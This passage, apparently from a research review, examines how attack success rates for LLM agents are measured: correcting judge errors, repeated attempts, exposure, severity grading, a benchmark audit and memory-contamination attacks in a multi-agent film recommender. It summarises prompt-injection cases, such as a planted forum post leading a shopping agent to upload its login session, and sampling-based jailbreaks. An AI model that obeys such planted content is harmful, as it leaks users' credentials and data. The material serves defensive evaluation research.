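Norman and colleagues report an even larger gap on MT-Bench, a set of answer pairs with human preferences, where 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Part of this gap is probably an artefact, because the 85% leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them. With two equally common labels and no ties, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. The full table of judge labels against human labels is therefore worth publishing, because readers can calculate either figure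 from it.

A judge that does well on one task may do poorly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers. None of these tasks involved deciding whether an attack had succeeded, so the rankings are little help in choosing a judge for attacks on agents' memories.

### Correcting the rate for the judge's errors

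For yes-or-no verdicts, two numbers describe how often a judge is wrong:

- Sensitivity is the share of truly contaminated memories that the judge labels contaminated.
- Specificity is the share of truly clean memories that the judge labels clean.

"Truly" here means according to people who applied a written definition. If a team knows both numbers, it can estimate the true rate from the observed one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. The derivation, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, starts from the relation given earlier between the measured and the true rate. There, *t* was the sensitivity and *f* was 1 − specificity, so

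observed rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, correcting for its errors lowers an observed rate of 20% modestly, to 0.15/0.85, or 17.6%. The same correction lowers an observed rate of 6% to 0.01/0.85, or 1.2%. Among 1,000 memories with a true rate of 1.2%, the judge would flag about 60, and 49 of those would be false alarms.

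The correction matters most for systems that resist attack well. Suppose a defence lowers the observed rate from 20% to 6%. That is a 70% reduction in contamination before correction and 93% after it. This judge's raw rates are too high when the true rate is below 33% and too low when it is above. A true rate of 40% would appear as 39%, so an evaluator who checked the judge only on a highly contaminated system might think it needed no correction.

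The formula can also give impossible rates. An observed rate of 3% becomes −2.4%, because this judge should flag 5% of memories even if none are contaminated. Either chance produced unusually few false alarms, or the true specificity is higher than 0.95. Reporting the result as 0% without comment would hide this discrepancy.

### Uncertainty from a small labelled sample

Nobody knows a judge's exact sensitivity and specificity. A team estimates them from a calibration sample, a set of items that both people and the judge have labelled. Its size limits how precise the corrected rate can be. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance, where *p* is the observed rate over *n* independent test cases, θ the corrected rate, *Se* the sensitivity from *m*₁ contaminated examples, and *Sp* the specificity from *m*₀ clean ones:

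[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + θ² *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁ ] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²

The table applies this to the same judge with 400 independent test cases. Of the labelled examples, 60% are clean and 40% contaminated.

| Labelled examples | Standard error at 20% observed (points) | Standard error at 6% observed (points) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
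| Unlimited | 2.4 | 1.4 |

With 100 labelled examples, the corrected 1.2% has a 95% interval from 0 to about 8%. The correction removes the bias, but the interval is too wide to show that the system is nearly free of contamination. More test cases would narrow it only a little, because most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate. At low contamination rates, labelling time is therefore better spent on clean memories. If 90 of the 100 examples are clean, the standard error at 6% falls from 3.6 to 3.0 points. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten examples of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

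*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a real study, in which GPT-5.4 decided whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Because the specificity of 0.968 is based on only three mistakes, the true false-alarm rate could reasonably be anywhere from 1% to 9%. To include this uncertainty, the researchers resampled the reviewed papers 10,000 times, each time also drawing new values for sensitivity and specificity and recalculating the corrected rate. They used the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

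The same method works for a recommender simulation if the team resamples whole runs instead of papers. The first term of the variance formula assumes independent cases, so it would be too small for a simulation.

### Error rates from another test

Labelling is slow, so measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them saves time. Lee and colleagues show that the rates can be reused even if the share of positive cases changes, as long as the judge's errors depend only on the true label, not on the model or attack that produced the text.

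*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what can happen when this assumption fails. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions with known solutions. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate according to the known solutions, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used one set of error rates for both models increased the estimated deficit to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3 that excluded the true difference.

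The cause is the formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. The formula divides any error in the assumed specificity by J, so the same error shifts the corrected rate more when the judge is weak. A specificity error of 5 points shifts a low corrected rate by about 6 points if J is 0.85 and by about 17 points if J is 0.3.

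Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. Another method, PPI++, starts from the average of the human labels and uses the judge's verdicts only to adjust it. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval that excluded the true difference. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, along with the difference in J between systems and its interval, and weakening the claim if J is low or differs clearly. The shared correction can still mislead when this check raises no concern. In mathematics, it put Gemma significantly behind even though the two models were almost equally accurate and the judge's quality did not differ clearly between them.

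These were judgments of correctness, but safety judges have the same weakness. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing only the style of a model's output could raise a judge's false-negative rate, the share of harmful outputs it misses, by up to 0.24. Suppose a defence rewrites memories in a new style without removing any contamination, and the new style lowers the judge's sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.66. A true rate of 40% would then be measured as 39% before the defence and 29% after it. Correcting both figures with the old error rates would increase the false improvement from 10 to 11 points.

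For a recommender, it makes sense to label separate samples for the defended and undefended systems, and for user memories and film descriptions. Memories from early and late turns may also need separate samples, since planted text could become harder to recognise after several rewrites. A team that can't label this much can concentrate on the two systems it wants to compare. Hu and colleagues left this calibration to future work, so readers cannot yet correct the paper's attack success rates.

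### The judge configuration

Another team can use a judge's published error rate only if it can run the same judge, and the model's name is not enough for that. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) counts each combination of a model and a prompt as a separate judge, and finds that the best prompt depends heavily on the model. A full record needs several items besides the model and prompt.

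| What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Dated model version and provider | The model changes behind an unchanged name, or another provider treats the request differently |
| Full prompt | A second team writes its own instructions and so tests a different judge |
| Rubric, with borderline examples | A memory that rejects the planted genre counts as contaminated in one test and clean in another |
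| Decoding settings, including defaults | A hidden default adds random flips, or a length limit cuts off the verdict |
| Evidence shown to the judge | A judge that sees only the current memory mistakes an agent's original taste for planted content |
| Parsing and refusal rules | Unreadable or blocked answers count as clean |
| Number of calls per item | A verdict that would flip on the next call looks settled |
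| Aggregation rule | One team takes the majority and another counts any positive answer |
| Calibration data | Readers cannot correct the rate or check whether the error rates apply to their own system |
| Raw verdicts | Nobody can recount the results under another rule or find the unstable items |

Alloula and colleagues cover several of these items by publishing their full safety definition, judge model versions and prompt templates. The rubric is worth publishing in full because, in tests of automated grading by RAND, a research organisation, giving the grader a single rubric reduced its error by 9 to 25 percentage points. More complicated methods did worse. Besides temperature, the decoding settings in OpenAI's documentation for its grading tool include the seed, maximum length, reasoning effort and top-p, a related sampling setting.

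The parsing rules that turn a judge's text into a number are easy to overlook because they are usually only a few lines of code. OpenAI's tool gives a score of 0 to any answer that is not a number. If 1 means contaminated and 0 means clean, a reply such as "I can't help with this" is therefore counted as a clean memory. Suppose 30 of 75 benign agents are contaminated and the judge refuses to answer for six of the contaminated ones. The reported rate is then 32% instead of 40%. A testing tool from Drupal, a web-publishing project, handles a similar problem more safely by recording a score outside the permitted range as a judge error, not as a zero.

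Gemini 1.5 Pro often left out closing brackets, so Biskupski and Kleber wrote a more tolerant parser to avoid losing its verdicts. They had to drop three OpenAI models because content filters blocked requests that looked harmful. A filter that blocks only some requests would be worse for a safety test, because most of the missing verdicts would probably be for the most harmful cases.

A judge should be calibrated with the same number of calls and the same aggregation rule as in the test. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of clean memories in a single call, and its errors are independent between calls, a rule that counts any positive among five calls would flag 23% of clean memories. The specificity measured with single calls would be 95%, while the specificity in the test would be 77%.

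Combining several models does not remove the mistakes they share. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with people who rated answers in Indian languages. On two subjective criteria, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but their agreement with people was 58% and 66% as high as agreement between people. Averaging more judges brought the scores closer to the ratings the judges shared, not to the human ratings. On a criterion with checkable requirements, the judges' agreement with people was 88% of the human level. This is a good reason to define contamination in terms that someone can check in the text.

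Researchers should also report who labelled the calibration data, what definition the labellers used and how they settled disagreements. Biskupski and Kleber relied on a single annotator, so readers cannot tell a judge's error from an unusual human decision.

### When the judge model is retired

Companies update and withdraw models, sometimes without notice. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded commercial models from its attack targets partly for this reason. A judge can be withdrawn too, and what a team can still do afterwards depends on what it saved.

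If a team saved the system's outputs, a new judge can label them. If the team also kept the human-labelled sample, it can run the new judge on the same examples and measure its sensitivity and specificity without new human labelling, as Fiedler points out. The rates corrected for each judge's errors should then agree within their uncertainty, even if the raw rates differ. It is better to do this while both judges are still available, because the team can then inspect by hand the items the two judges label differently.

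If a team saved only the verdicts, it can try another aggregation rule but cannot check any of the labels. If it saved only the final percentage, it can do neither. Rerunning the simulation would produce different memories, and the team cannot rerun it if the agents' own model has also been retired.

Limited storage is rarely a good reason not to keep the files. A run of 200 turns with 150 benign agents produces 30,000 memory states, which take up about 60 megabytes at two kilobytes each. Extraction tests may need restricted access because their outputs can contain personal details, but a team can still keep the files and let other researchers apply to use them.

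## What does a single attack success rate leave out?

Even with a perfect judge, two attack success rates (ASRs) may not be comparable, because they can measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues argue this by treating each ASR as an estimate of an underlying quantity, such as the chance that an attacker gets a harmful answer to a certain kind of request. A claim that one system is safer than another is a claim about these quantities.

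Two ASRs therefore support such a claim if the underlying quantities are worth comparing, which the paper calls conceptual coherence, and each ASR is a valid measure of its own quantity. In the paper's medical example of a failure of conceptual coherence, one group's survival rate covers two years and another's covers three, so comparing them gives little evidence about which treatment is better, however many patients there are.

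To define an attack success rate, a team has to specify what counts as success, which population of harmful requests the rate covers, and what the attacker can do, including how many attempts are allowed. A comparison of two systems can be unfair even if both are tested with the same procedure. For instance, if developers trained the second version of a model on the test questions, the test no longer measures the same thing. Results from different procedures can also be comparable. A test of toxic language in Canada needs different prompts in English and French, but it can use one definition of toxicity for both.

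### One response against 392

In one of the paper's examples, Huang and colleagues compared their attack, Generation Exploitation, with GCG, which searches for a string of characters. On Llama 2 13B Chat, an older open model, they reported ASRs of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG.

Generation Exploitation varies the settings that control how the model samples its text. For each request, Huang and colleagues collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 in total. A scoring model picked the most harmful-looking response, and the attack counted as a success if the judge also labeled that response harmful. GCG was judged on one response per request, after 500 steps of searching. If an attack has a 1% chance of success on each response, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 responses.

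Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two sizes of Llama 2 with the same 100 requests. With one response per request, the attack success rate stayed near 20% under every setting except the highest temperatures. With 49 responses per request, the share of requests that had at least one success rose as temperature increased. Much of the new attack's apparent advantage therefore seems to come from the number of attempts.

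This is good evidence that the published figures do not show which attack is better, but it does not show that GCG is. The 89% is still a reasonable estimate of how often someone willing to collect 392 responses gets what they want. The paper suggests a fairer comparison in which GCG succeeds if any of 392 of its search steps works. That equalizes the number of responses, but GCG's search also takes computing time, and some attackers may care more about cost than about the number of responses.

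The researchers also tried asking the same question repeatedly without an attack. They took 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 attacks and collected 50 responses to each from Llama 2 7B Chat at a temperature of 2.0. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 attacks had reached 88% on this model, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The judges were not identical, so the gap between 83% and 88% is too small to interpret, but a new attack should at least beat plain repetition with the same number of attempts.

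### How attempts add up

If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

With a 2% chance per attempt, this formula gives 64% for 50 attempts. But it applies to a single request, and using it on an average over many requests can give a badly wrong result. The three invented test sets below all have an average chance of 2% per attempt.

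| How the 2% is spread across requests | Requests with a success in 50 attempts (%) |
|---|---:|
| Every request has a 2% chance | 64 |
| One request in ten has a 20% chance, the rest none | 10 |
| One request in fifty always succeeds, the rest never | 2 |

The same effect explains the temperature result. Raising the temperature made success less likely for many requests but gave others a small chance where they had almost none. The average success rate hardly changed, but more requests succeeded at least once within 49 attempts.

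In a recommender simulation, the number of attempts is harder to see. A user agent may read many contaminated film descriptions before the judge examines its memory. If it reads ten, and each has an independent 5% chance of permanently contaminating the memory, the ASR will be about 40%. The same ASR in a test where each agent reads only one planted instruction would indicate a much more vulnerable agent.

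### The chance of holding every time

An attacker may need to succeed only once, while a company may need its agent to behave correctly every time. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service agents, introduced a measure called pass^k for this second case. It is the chance that all *k* independent trials of the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. For a task with *c* successes in *n* trials, the estimate is

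C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *n*. With 8 successes in 10 trials and *k* = 3, this is 56/120, or 0.47. The older measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* trials succeeds. Here it is 1, because there are only two failures and any three trials must include a success. The same ten trials therefore give 0.47, 0.8 or 1, depending on the measure.

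Real agents show similar gaps. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a capability test on analytical tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 54.2% of 48 tasks, but succeeded all three times on only 31.2%. Bjarnason and colleagues complain that papers too often report a success rate from a single run, which cannot reveal such a gap.

Cubing the observed rate of 0.8 gives 0.51, which is slightly too high. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that cubing lets the same successful run count more than once, whereas the *τ-bench* formula averages over sets of different runs. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) still uses the simpler calculation, because the *τ-bench* formula gives zero whenever there are fewer than *k* successes. The *τ-bench* formula is better for an average over many tasks, but a zero on one task does not prove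 that the agent could never succeed *k* times in a row.

A safety report also has to specify whether a "success" is the agent's or the attacker's. *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) counts a trial as a success if the agent satisfies every security check, so pass^1 is 1 minus the ASR. If the 8 successes in the example are trials in which the agent resisted the attack, the chance that it resists three times in a row is 0.47, and the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in three attempts is 0.53. Calculating pass^3 from the attacker's two successes would instead give 0, which is the estimated chance that the attack works three times in a row and makes the agent look much safer than it is.

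For nine models tested with different simulated users, pass^k, the chance that all *k* runs of a task succeed, fell from 0.722 at *k* = 1 to 0.596 at *k* = 5. The chance of at least one failure was 28% in one run and 40% in five. If every task had the same 72.2% success rate, pass^5 would have been 0.196, so most of the failures were concentrated in certain tasks.

The choice of *k* can also change a ranking. In a single run, agents resisted misuse of computing infrastructure more often (58%) than poisoned emails (52%). Over five runs, they resisted infrastructure misuse less often (40%) than poisoned emails (43%).

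All these formulas assume independent trials. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that earlier attempts must not affect later ones. A recommender stores everything in memory, so unless a team restores every agent's starting memory before each trial, the *k* trials are really one long attack. Trials can also share a hidden condition, such as a busy server. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that the chance that all *k* trials succeed is then at least as high as the single-trial rate raised to the power *k*, and suggests treating a large gap between the two as a warning that the trials are not independent.

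### Harmful requests that are harmless

Chouldechova and colleagues also examined the 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had used. Even without an attack, models answered between 31% and 52% of the requests in ways that counted as successes. Some of them are plainly innocent, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

Chu and colleagues reported ASRs above 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the political activities category. The reviewers judged that answering one of the category's ten requests would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline and answering two would be clearly acceptable. Much of the high ASR may therefore come from the models answering harmless questions. Categories are also hard to compare because nobody has checked that their requests are equally difficult.

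A recommender test could have a similar flaw if attackers plant a taste that many user agents would develop anyway. Running the simulation once without attackers would show how often the judge still reports contamination.

### Attacks that never reach the agent

A low ASR is evidence of resistance only if the agent encountered the attack. *From Monoliths to Swarms* compares single-agent and multi-agent web systems and reports separately whether agents encountered the attack. In one attack, a shopping agent runs into a checkout error, and a planted forum post advises it to upload its login session to an attacker-controlled site.

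With GPT-5.2, this attack succeeded in 61% of 72 trials. In another 21%, the agent never reached the post and gave no warning, so the researchers labelled those trials inconclusive. In the trials where it did reach the post, the ASR was 77%. The 61% measures how often the whole set-up leads to a leak, while the 77% measures how often the agent leaks once it meets the attack.

Counting only exposed trials can also hide a good defence. Another attack is designed to trap agents in a loop where they keep handing a task back to each other. In 36 trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never reached the site that sets the trap. In 92% of the trials, it recognized something suspicious, warned the user and stopped, which the researchers rightly count as successful defence. The study lists the ASR among exposed trials as 0%, but the figure is undefined because there were no exposed trials.

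Even the ordinary 0% attack success rate leaves out information that the agents disclosed. In every run without extra safety instructions, they told the attacker's first site what role they had. The success criterion does not count this, although an attacker could use the information later.

Some agents also encounter the attack but fail to carry it out because of an error. In the session-upload test, 22 of 26 failed attacks on the GPT multi-agent systems ended because an agent wrongly concluded that it lacked a tool. GPT-5.2 had an ASR of 47% as a multi-agent system and 75% as a single agent, but this is weak evidence that dividing the work made it safer, because the multi-agent ASR might rise if someone fixed the confusion about tools.

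How often the agent warns the user is worth reporting separately. In a phishing test, GPT-5.4 resisted the attack in 57% of trials but warned the user in only 1%, so most users would not have learned of the attempt to steal their password.

For a recommender, exposure could be measured as the share of benign user agents that have read at least one contaminated text. If 30 of 75 benign agents are contaminated and 50 have read such a text, the ASR is 40% overall and 60% among exposed agents. A defence that hides contaminated films would lower the overall ASR but not necessarily the ASR among exposed agents.

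### An audit of one benchmark

Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited a benchmark in which agents handle emails, files and a database, and found four defects:

- **Delivery.** The program inserted the planted instruction only if a text field matched one of four fixed phrases. It never delivered 39 of the 43 attacks, but still counted them as trials.
- **Success.** The program recorded a successful attack whenever the agent used the tool that the attacker wanted it to use, whatever it did with the tool. Many legitimate tasks needed the same tool.
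- **False rejections.** The program blamed the defence when a task failed for another reason, such as a missing file.
- **Records.** The program saved only percentages, so nobody could discover the other defects from the results.

Shaw built a corrected test and scored the same saved runs by the old and new rules.

| Measure | Old method | Corrected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attacks delivered | 4 of 43 | 43 of 43 |
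| ASR (258 attack runs) | 21.7% | 1.2% |
| False rejections (282 harmless runs) | 10.3% | 6.7% |

The ASR comparison is convincing because only the scoring rule changed. Of the 258 runs, 53 had counted as successful attacks even though the agent had not done what the attacker wanted. This error made agents look less safe, whereas the crashed runs in Agent Security Bench made them look safer.

The paper's most striking result needs more caution because the attacks changed when the scoring was corrected. Llama 3.1 8B had an ASR of 62.8% on the old benchmark and 0% on the corrected one, but most of the old trials used a single crude instruction, while the new ones used 43 subtler attacks. Shaw acknowledges that resisting subtle attacks does not prove that a model would resist crude ones. Llama reached the planted text in 41 of the 43 trials, so lack of exposure does not explain the result. With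 so few trials, the true ASR could still be as high as 8%.

The corrected false-rejection rate still includes ordinary mistakes, because it measures the share of harmless tasks in which the agent did not use all the required tools. Shaw argues that a system with no defence cannot falsely reject anything, yet reports a rate of 7.7% for GPT-5.6 Terra with no defence. The change from the undefended rate is a better measure of a defence's own effect.

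The new program checks each test before running it to prevent the first two defects. It does not start if there is nowhere to insert the planted text, if the user's task would never lead the agent to read it, or if the attacker could never achieve their goal. A recommender team could similarly confirm that each planted description is in the catalogue and that at least one benign agent is due to read it. The audit covers one unnamed benchmark and has a single author, so it does not show how common these defects are.

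### How bad the outcome was

A yes-or-no verdict scores a deleted draft the same as a leaked document if each was the attacker's goal. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) instead grades each trial by the worst thing the agent did to advance the attack.

| Level | Worst outcome |
|---|---|
| L0 | No harmful action |
| L1 | The agent tried a harmful action, but a control blocked it |
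| L2 | A reversible action that affected only the user |
| L3 | An irreversible action that affected only the user |
| L4 | An effect on another person, an outside address or shared data |
| L5 | New access or privileges for someone |
| L6 | Several completed harmful actions of increasing severity |

A program assigns the level from the record of tool calls, using a table of what each tool can do. Owiredu-Ashley tested four models on AgentDojo's office tasks. Three never took a harmful action, so all the differences below come from GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

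Spotlighting is a defence that marks text from outside sources so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. It lowered the benchmark's attack success rate from 48% to 40%. The severity levels show how a different threshold for success would affect this result.

| What counts as success | No defence (%) | Spotlighting (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| The benchmark's own rule | 48 | 40 |
| L3 or above | 70 | 62 |
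| L4 or above | 62 | 54 |
| L5 or above | 2 | 6 |

The defence appears helpful at the first three thresholds and harmful at the last. Owiredu-Ashley concludes that the attacks the defence failed to stop became more dangerous, but the evidence is an increase from one trial in 50 to three. If these four trials were divided at random between the two groups, a split at least this uneven would occur about 62% of the time. The table is stronger evidence that the choice of threshold affects the result than it is that spotlighting is dangerous.

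A second defence, which removed risky tools, lowered the ASR from 40% to 0%. But in one of the 55 defended trials, the agent could not email the attacker and instead invited the attacker's address to a calendar event. The benchmark checked only for an email and recorded a failed attack, so the 0% ASR did not mean that nothing got through.

The order of the levels is partly a value judgement. For example, deleting a user's only copy of an important file (L3) ranks below sending a trivial calendar invitation to an outsider (L4). Averaging the levels is also unwise, because L6 is not necessarily twice as bad as L3. Reporting the number of trials at each level avoids both problems.

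The three language-model judges closely matched the program's levels, but all of them graded every L6 trial as L4. They recognized the worst single action but missed the escalation. Only three trials were L6, so this error needs more testing.

Some kinds of harm need a different measure. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that distort an agent's analysis or waste computing resources, and reports relative error and resource amplification alongside the ASR. A comparable measure for a recommender would be how far the attack moved the planted films up users' rankings, because a contaminated memory does less damage if it never changes a recommendation.

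### False alarms and lost usefulness

A defence can make even an active agent less useful by blocking legitimate actions. In Shaw's tests of GPT-5.6 Terra, one defence used a second language model to review each tool call. One of 43 attacks succeeded with or without the review, but failures on harmless tasks rose from 4 to 6 out of 52 with it. The two extra failures could be due to chance. The reviewer's decisions are more direct evidence, as it blocked 6% of legitimate calls and missed the one malicious call.

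False alarms matter more in deployment than in a test, because most real activity is legitimate. If one call in 1,000 were malicious, a defence that caught every attack but also blocked 6% of legitimate calls would raise about 60 false alarms for each attack it caught.

Shaw also measures whether the agent finishes the user's task during an attack. This distinguishes a defence that blocks only the malicious step from one that stops the whole task. A recommender team could measure ranking quality for benign users with and without attackers, each with and without the defence. If the team measured only ASR, a defence that erases most of what user agents have learned could score very well.

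### When one number is enough

Aleksandrov and colleagues keep the attack success rate as their main measure because it is widely used and easy to understand. A single number does make it quick to compare many systems or check each new version of a product. A team that chooses its measure before running the test is also less tempted to report whichever one looks best.

This defence of the ASR holds when the other quantities stay roughly fixed. It is reasonable to rank two versions of the same recommender by ASR if they face the same attacks, with the same number of attempts and success criterion, and if exposure, severity and performance on harmless tasks are similar. The defence also holds if one system is at least as good on every measure. A team that only wants to find examples of failures does not need a rate.

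Several measures can be combined into a better headline number, but the weights are debatable. Shaw averages the share of attacks that fail and the share of harmless tasks that the agent handles properly. An agent that refuses everything then scores 50%, instead of the 100% it would get if only failed attacks counted. But few companies would agree with what equal weights imply, that a one-point rise in stolen bank details is as bad as a one-point rise in failed errands.

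DUMA-Bench combines the two less openly. A few of its 35 tasks are legitimate requests, such as a refund for a customer who has proved their identity. Because its ASR is always 1 minus pass^1, an agent that refuses such a refund apparently counts as successfully attacked.

Its main result also hides large differences between types of agent. Adding an active simulated user raised the average ASR across 14 models from 26.9% to 41.1%. The ASR rose from 2.2% to 61.5% for agents that run marketing campaigns, but fell slightly for email assistants, from 61.0% to 57.9%. The email figures are more useful than the average to someone choosing an email assistant.

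## How do the links between agents change a recommender's safety results?

When agents read what other agents have written, the attack success rate (ASR) depends partly on connectivity, meaning how many other agents each agent can affect and how often. Hu and colleagues varied connectivity in AgentCF. More links usually made attacks spread faster at first, but had a less consistent effect on how far they eventually spread. Many of the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

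### Two ways to add links

The first setting is the candidate count, *k*, the number of films each user agent deals with in a turn. Hu and colleagues tested 1, 2 and 3. The other is catalogue concentration, ρ, the number of users divided by the number of films. They always simulated 100 users, so catalogues of 200, 100 and 50 films gave ρ values of 0.5, 1 and 2. A developer chooses *k*, but ρ normally depends on the data.

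In one turn, each of the 100 user agents acts once and meets *k* films, so the average film agent has ρ*k* contacts, where ρ is 100 divided by the number of films. If a quarter of the user agents are attackers, as in the main runs, each contact has a 75% chance of being with a benign one, so a film agent with ρ*k* contacts has a 1 − 0.75^(ρ*k*) chance of meeting at least one attacker.

| Catalogue | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 |
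|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 films (ρ = 0.5) | 0.5 contacts, 13% | 1 contact, 25% | 1.5 contacts, 35% |
| 100 films (ρ = 1) | 1 contact, 25% | 2 contacts, 44% | 3 contacts, 58% |
| 50 films (ρ = 2) | 2 contacts, 44% | 4 contacts, 68% | 6 contacts, 82% |

The chance ranges from 13% to 82% across these nine combinations, but the published plots cover only five of them: the three values of *k* with 100 films, and the three catalogues with *k* = 2. In those five, it ranges from 25% to 68%. A user agent has *k* contacts per turn whatever the size of the catalogue, so concentration can affect it only indirectly, through how contaminated the films are.

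### Effects on six attacks

Hu and colleagues tested six attacks, listed here by goal.

| Attacker's goal | Effect of more candidates | Effect of a more concentrated catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaust the system's resources | Faster spread; *k* = 2 and 3 end level, above *k* = 1 | Faster early spread among films, otherwise no consistent order |
| Spread misinformation | Higher final level among films, no consistent order among users | Faster spread and higher final level among films, no consistent order among users |
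| Obtain personal information | Faster leakage; *k* = 2 and 3 end level, above *k* = 1 | Almost none |
| Obtain the system's instructions and structure | Faster leakage, but *k* = 2 ends highest | Almost none |
| Map the links, then plant content | Faster mapping and spread; *k* = 2 ends highest for mapping | Better mapping and more contaminated films, little change for users |
| Extract instructions, then plant harmful traits | Faster spread, with a gap that narrows later; little effect on extraction | More extraction, no consistent order for spread |

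Four of these attacks plant content. For each, Hu and colleagues classify early growth and final level separately for users and films, which gives 16 results for *k* and 16 for ρ. Raising *k* led to a consistent increase in 11 of the 16, and raising ρ did so in 4. If the three values tested differed only by chance, they would fall in increasing order one time in six, or in about 3 of 16 results. This check is rough because the 16 results are not independent, but it suggests that the overall pattern for *k* is real. The pattern for ρ is hard to distinguish from noise.

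The classification also involves some judgement. According to the text, higher *k* generally gives higher final levels for the last attack in the table, but the summary table records no consistent order.

Settings can rank differently on early growth in contamination than on its final level. When attackers spread misinformation, contamination of films at first grew fastest with *k* = 3, followed by *k* = 1 and then *k* = 2. By the end, films were still most contaminated with *k* = 3, but they were more contaminated with *k* = 2 than with *k* = 1. A team that stopped early would have concluded that two candidates were safer than one, the opposite of the final result.

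Part of the faster early growth comes from measuring time in turns. With *k* = 2, a user agent has as many contacts in 20 turns as it would in 40 turns with *k* = 1. If contamination depended only on the number of contacts, the *k* = 2 curve would rise faster even though each contact was no more dangerous. Plotting the curves against contacts as well as turns would separate the effect of more contacts from any change in the danger of each contact.

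More candidates also help an attacker who tries to map which users and films interact, but only up to a point. With *k* = 3, the attacker found more of the real links than with *k* = 2, but also guessed more false ones, which lowered the score. Hu and colleagues call this score F1, but define it as Jaccard similarity, the number of correctly guessed links divided by the number of links that are real, guessed or both. A Jaccard similarity of 0.30 corresponds to a standard F1 of 0.46, so a team using the standard formula would report a much higher score for the same guesses.

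### Which agents the attacker controls

In the misinformation test with *k* = 2, the ASR was 62.5% among films and 32.2% among users. The number of contacts cannot explain this gap, because with 100 users and 100 films, the average film agent has as many contacts per turn as a user agent. Hu and colleagues observe that users recover more often through benign interactions, which could help explain the gap, but they did not test this separately. Averaging users and films into one ASR would give about 47%, which is not close to the rate for either group.

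The results also depend on where the attack starts. An attack that began only in film descriptions contaminated users directly and then spread back to other films. A similar attack that began only in user profiles reached films but did not spread easily to other users, who were two steps away. The two attacks are fairly comparable because both planted a concept, but they come from different papers and may differ in other ways.

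The attacker's planted content also has to survive memory rewriting, which tends to correct odd wording but keep the meaning. Hu and colleagues found that, from the same starting point, an attack that altered wording did much worse than one that planted a concept.

They also varied the share of attackers from 10% to 75%. With two contacts per turn, this raises the chance of meeting at least one attacker from 19% to 94%. As the share rose, contamination grew faster and levelled off sooner. The ASR increased in both groups, but more among users than films. Reporting that "a quarter of agents were attackers" is therefore incomplete without the share in each group, because 50 hostile users with no hostile films is a different test from 25 of each.

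### Effects on four defences

Hu and colleagues tested four defences. G-Safeguard trains a detector on examples of known attackers, then stops suspected attackers from passing on messages. BlindGuard needs no such examples and looks for agents that behave unusually. T-Guard traces where contamination could have spread and restricts memory updates involving suspicious agents. M-Guard checks for leaked instructions, monitors important agents more closely and adds warnings to every agent's instructions.

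The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) without and with each of two defences. G-Safeguard was tested against the misinformation attack, and T-Guard was tested against the attack that maps links before planting content.

| *k* | ρ | G-Safeguard, users (%) | G-Safeguard, films (%) | T-Guard, users (%) | T-Guard, films (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 31.6 → 3.3 | 56.6 → 59.9 | 50.0 → 35.5 | 27.6 → 13.2 |
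| 2 | 1 | 32.2 → 5.9 | 62.5 → 47.4 | 64.5 → 50.0 | 73.7 → 52.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 30.3 → 5.3 | 75.0 → 50.0 | 68.4 → 32.9 | 81.6 → 50.0 |
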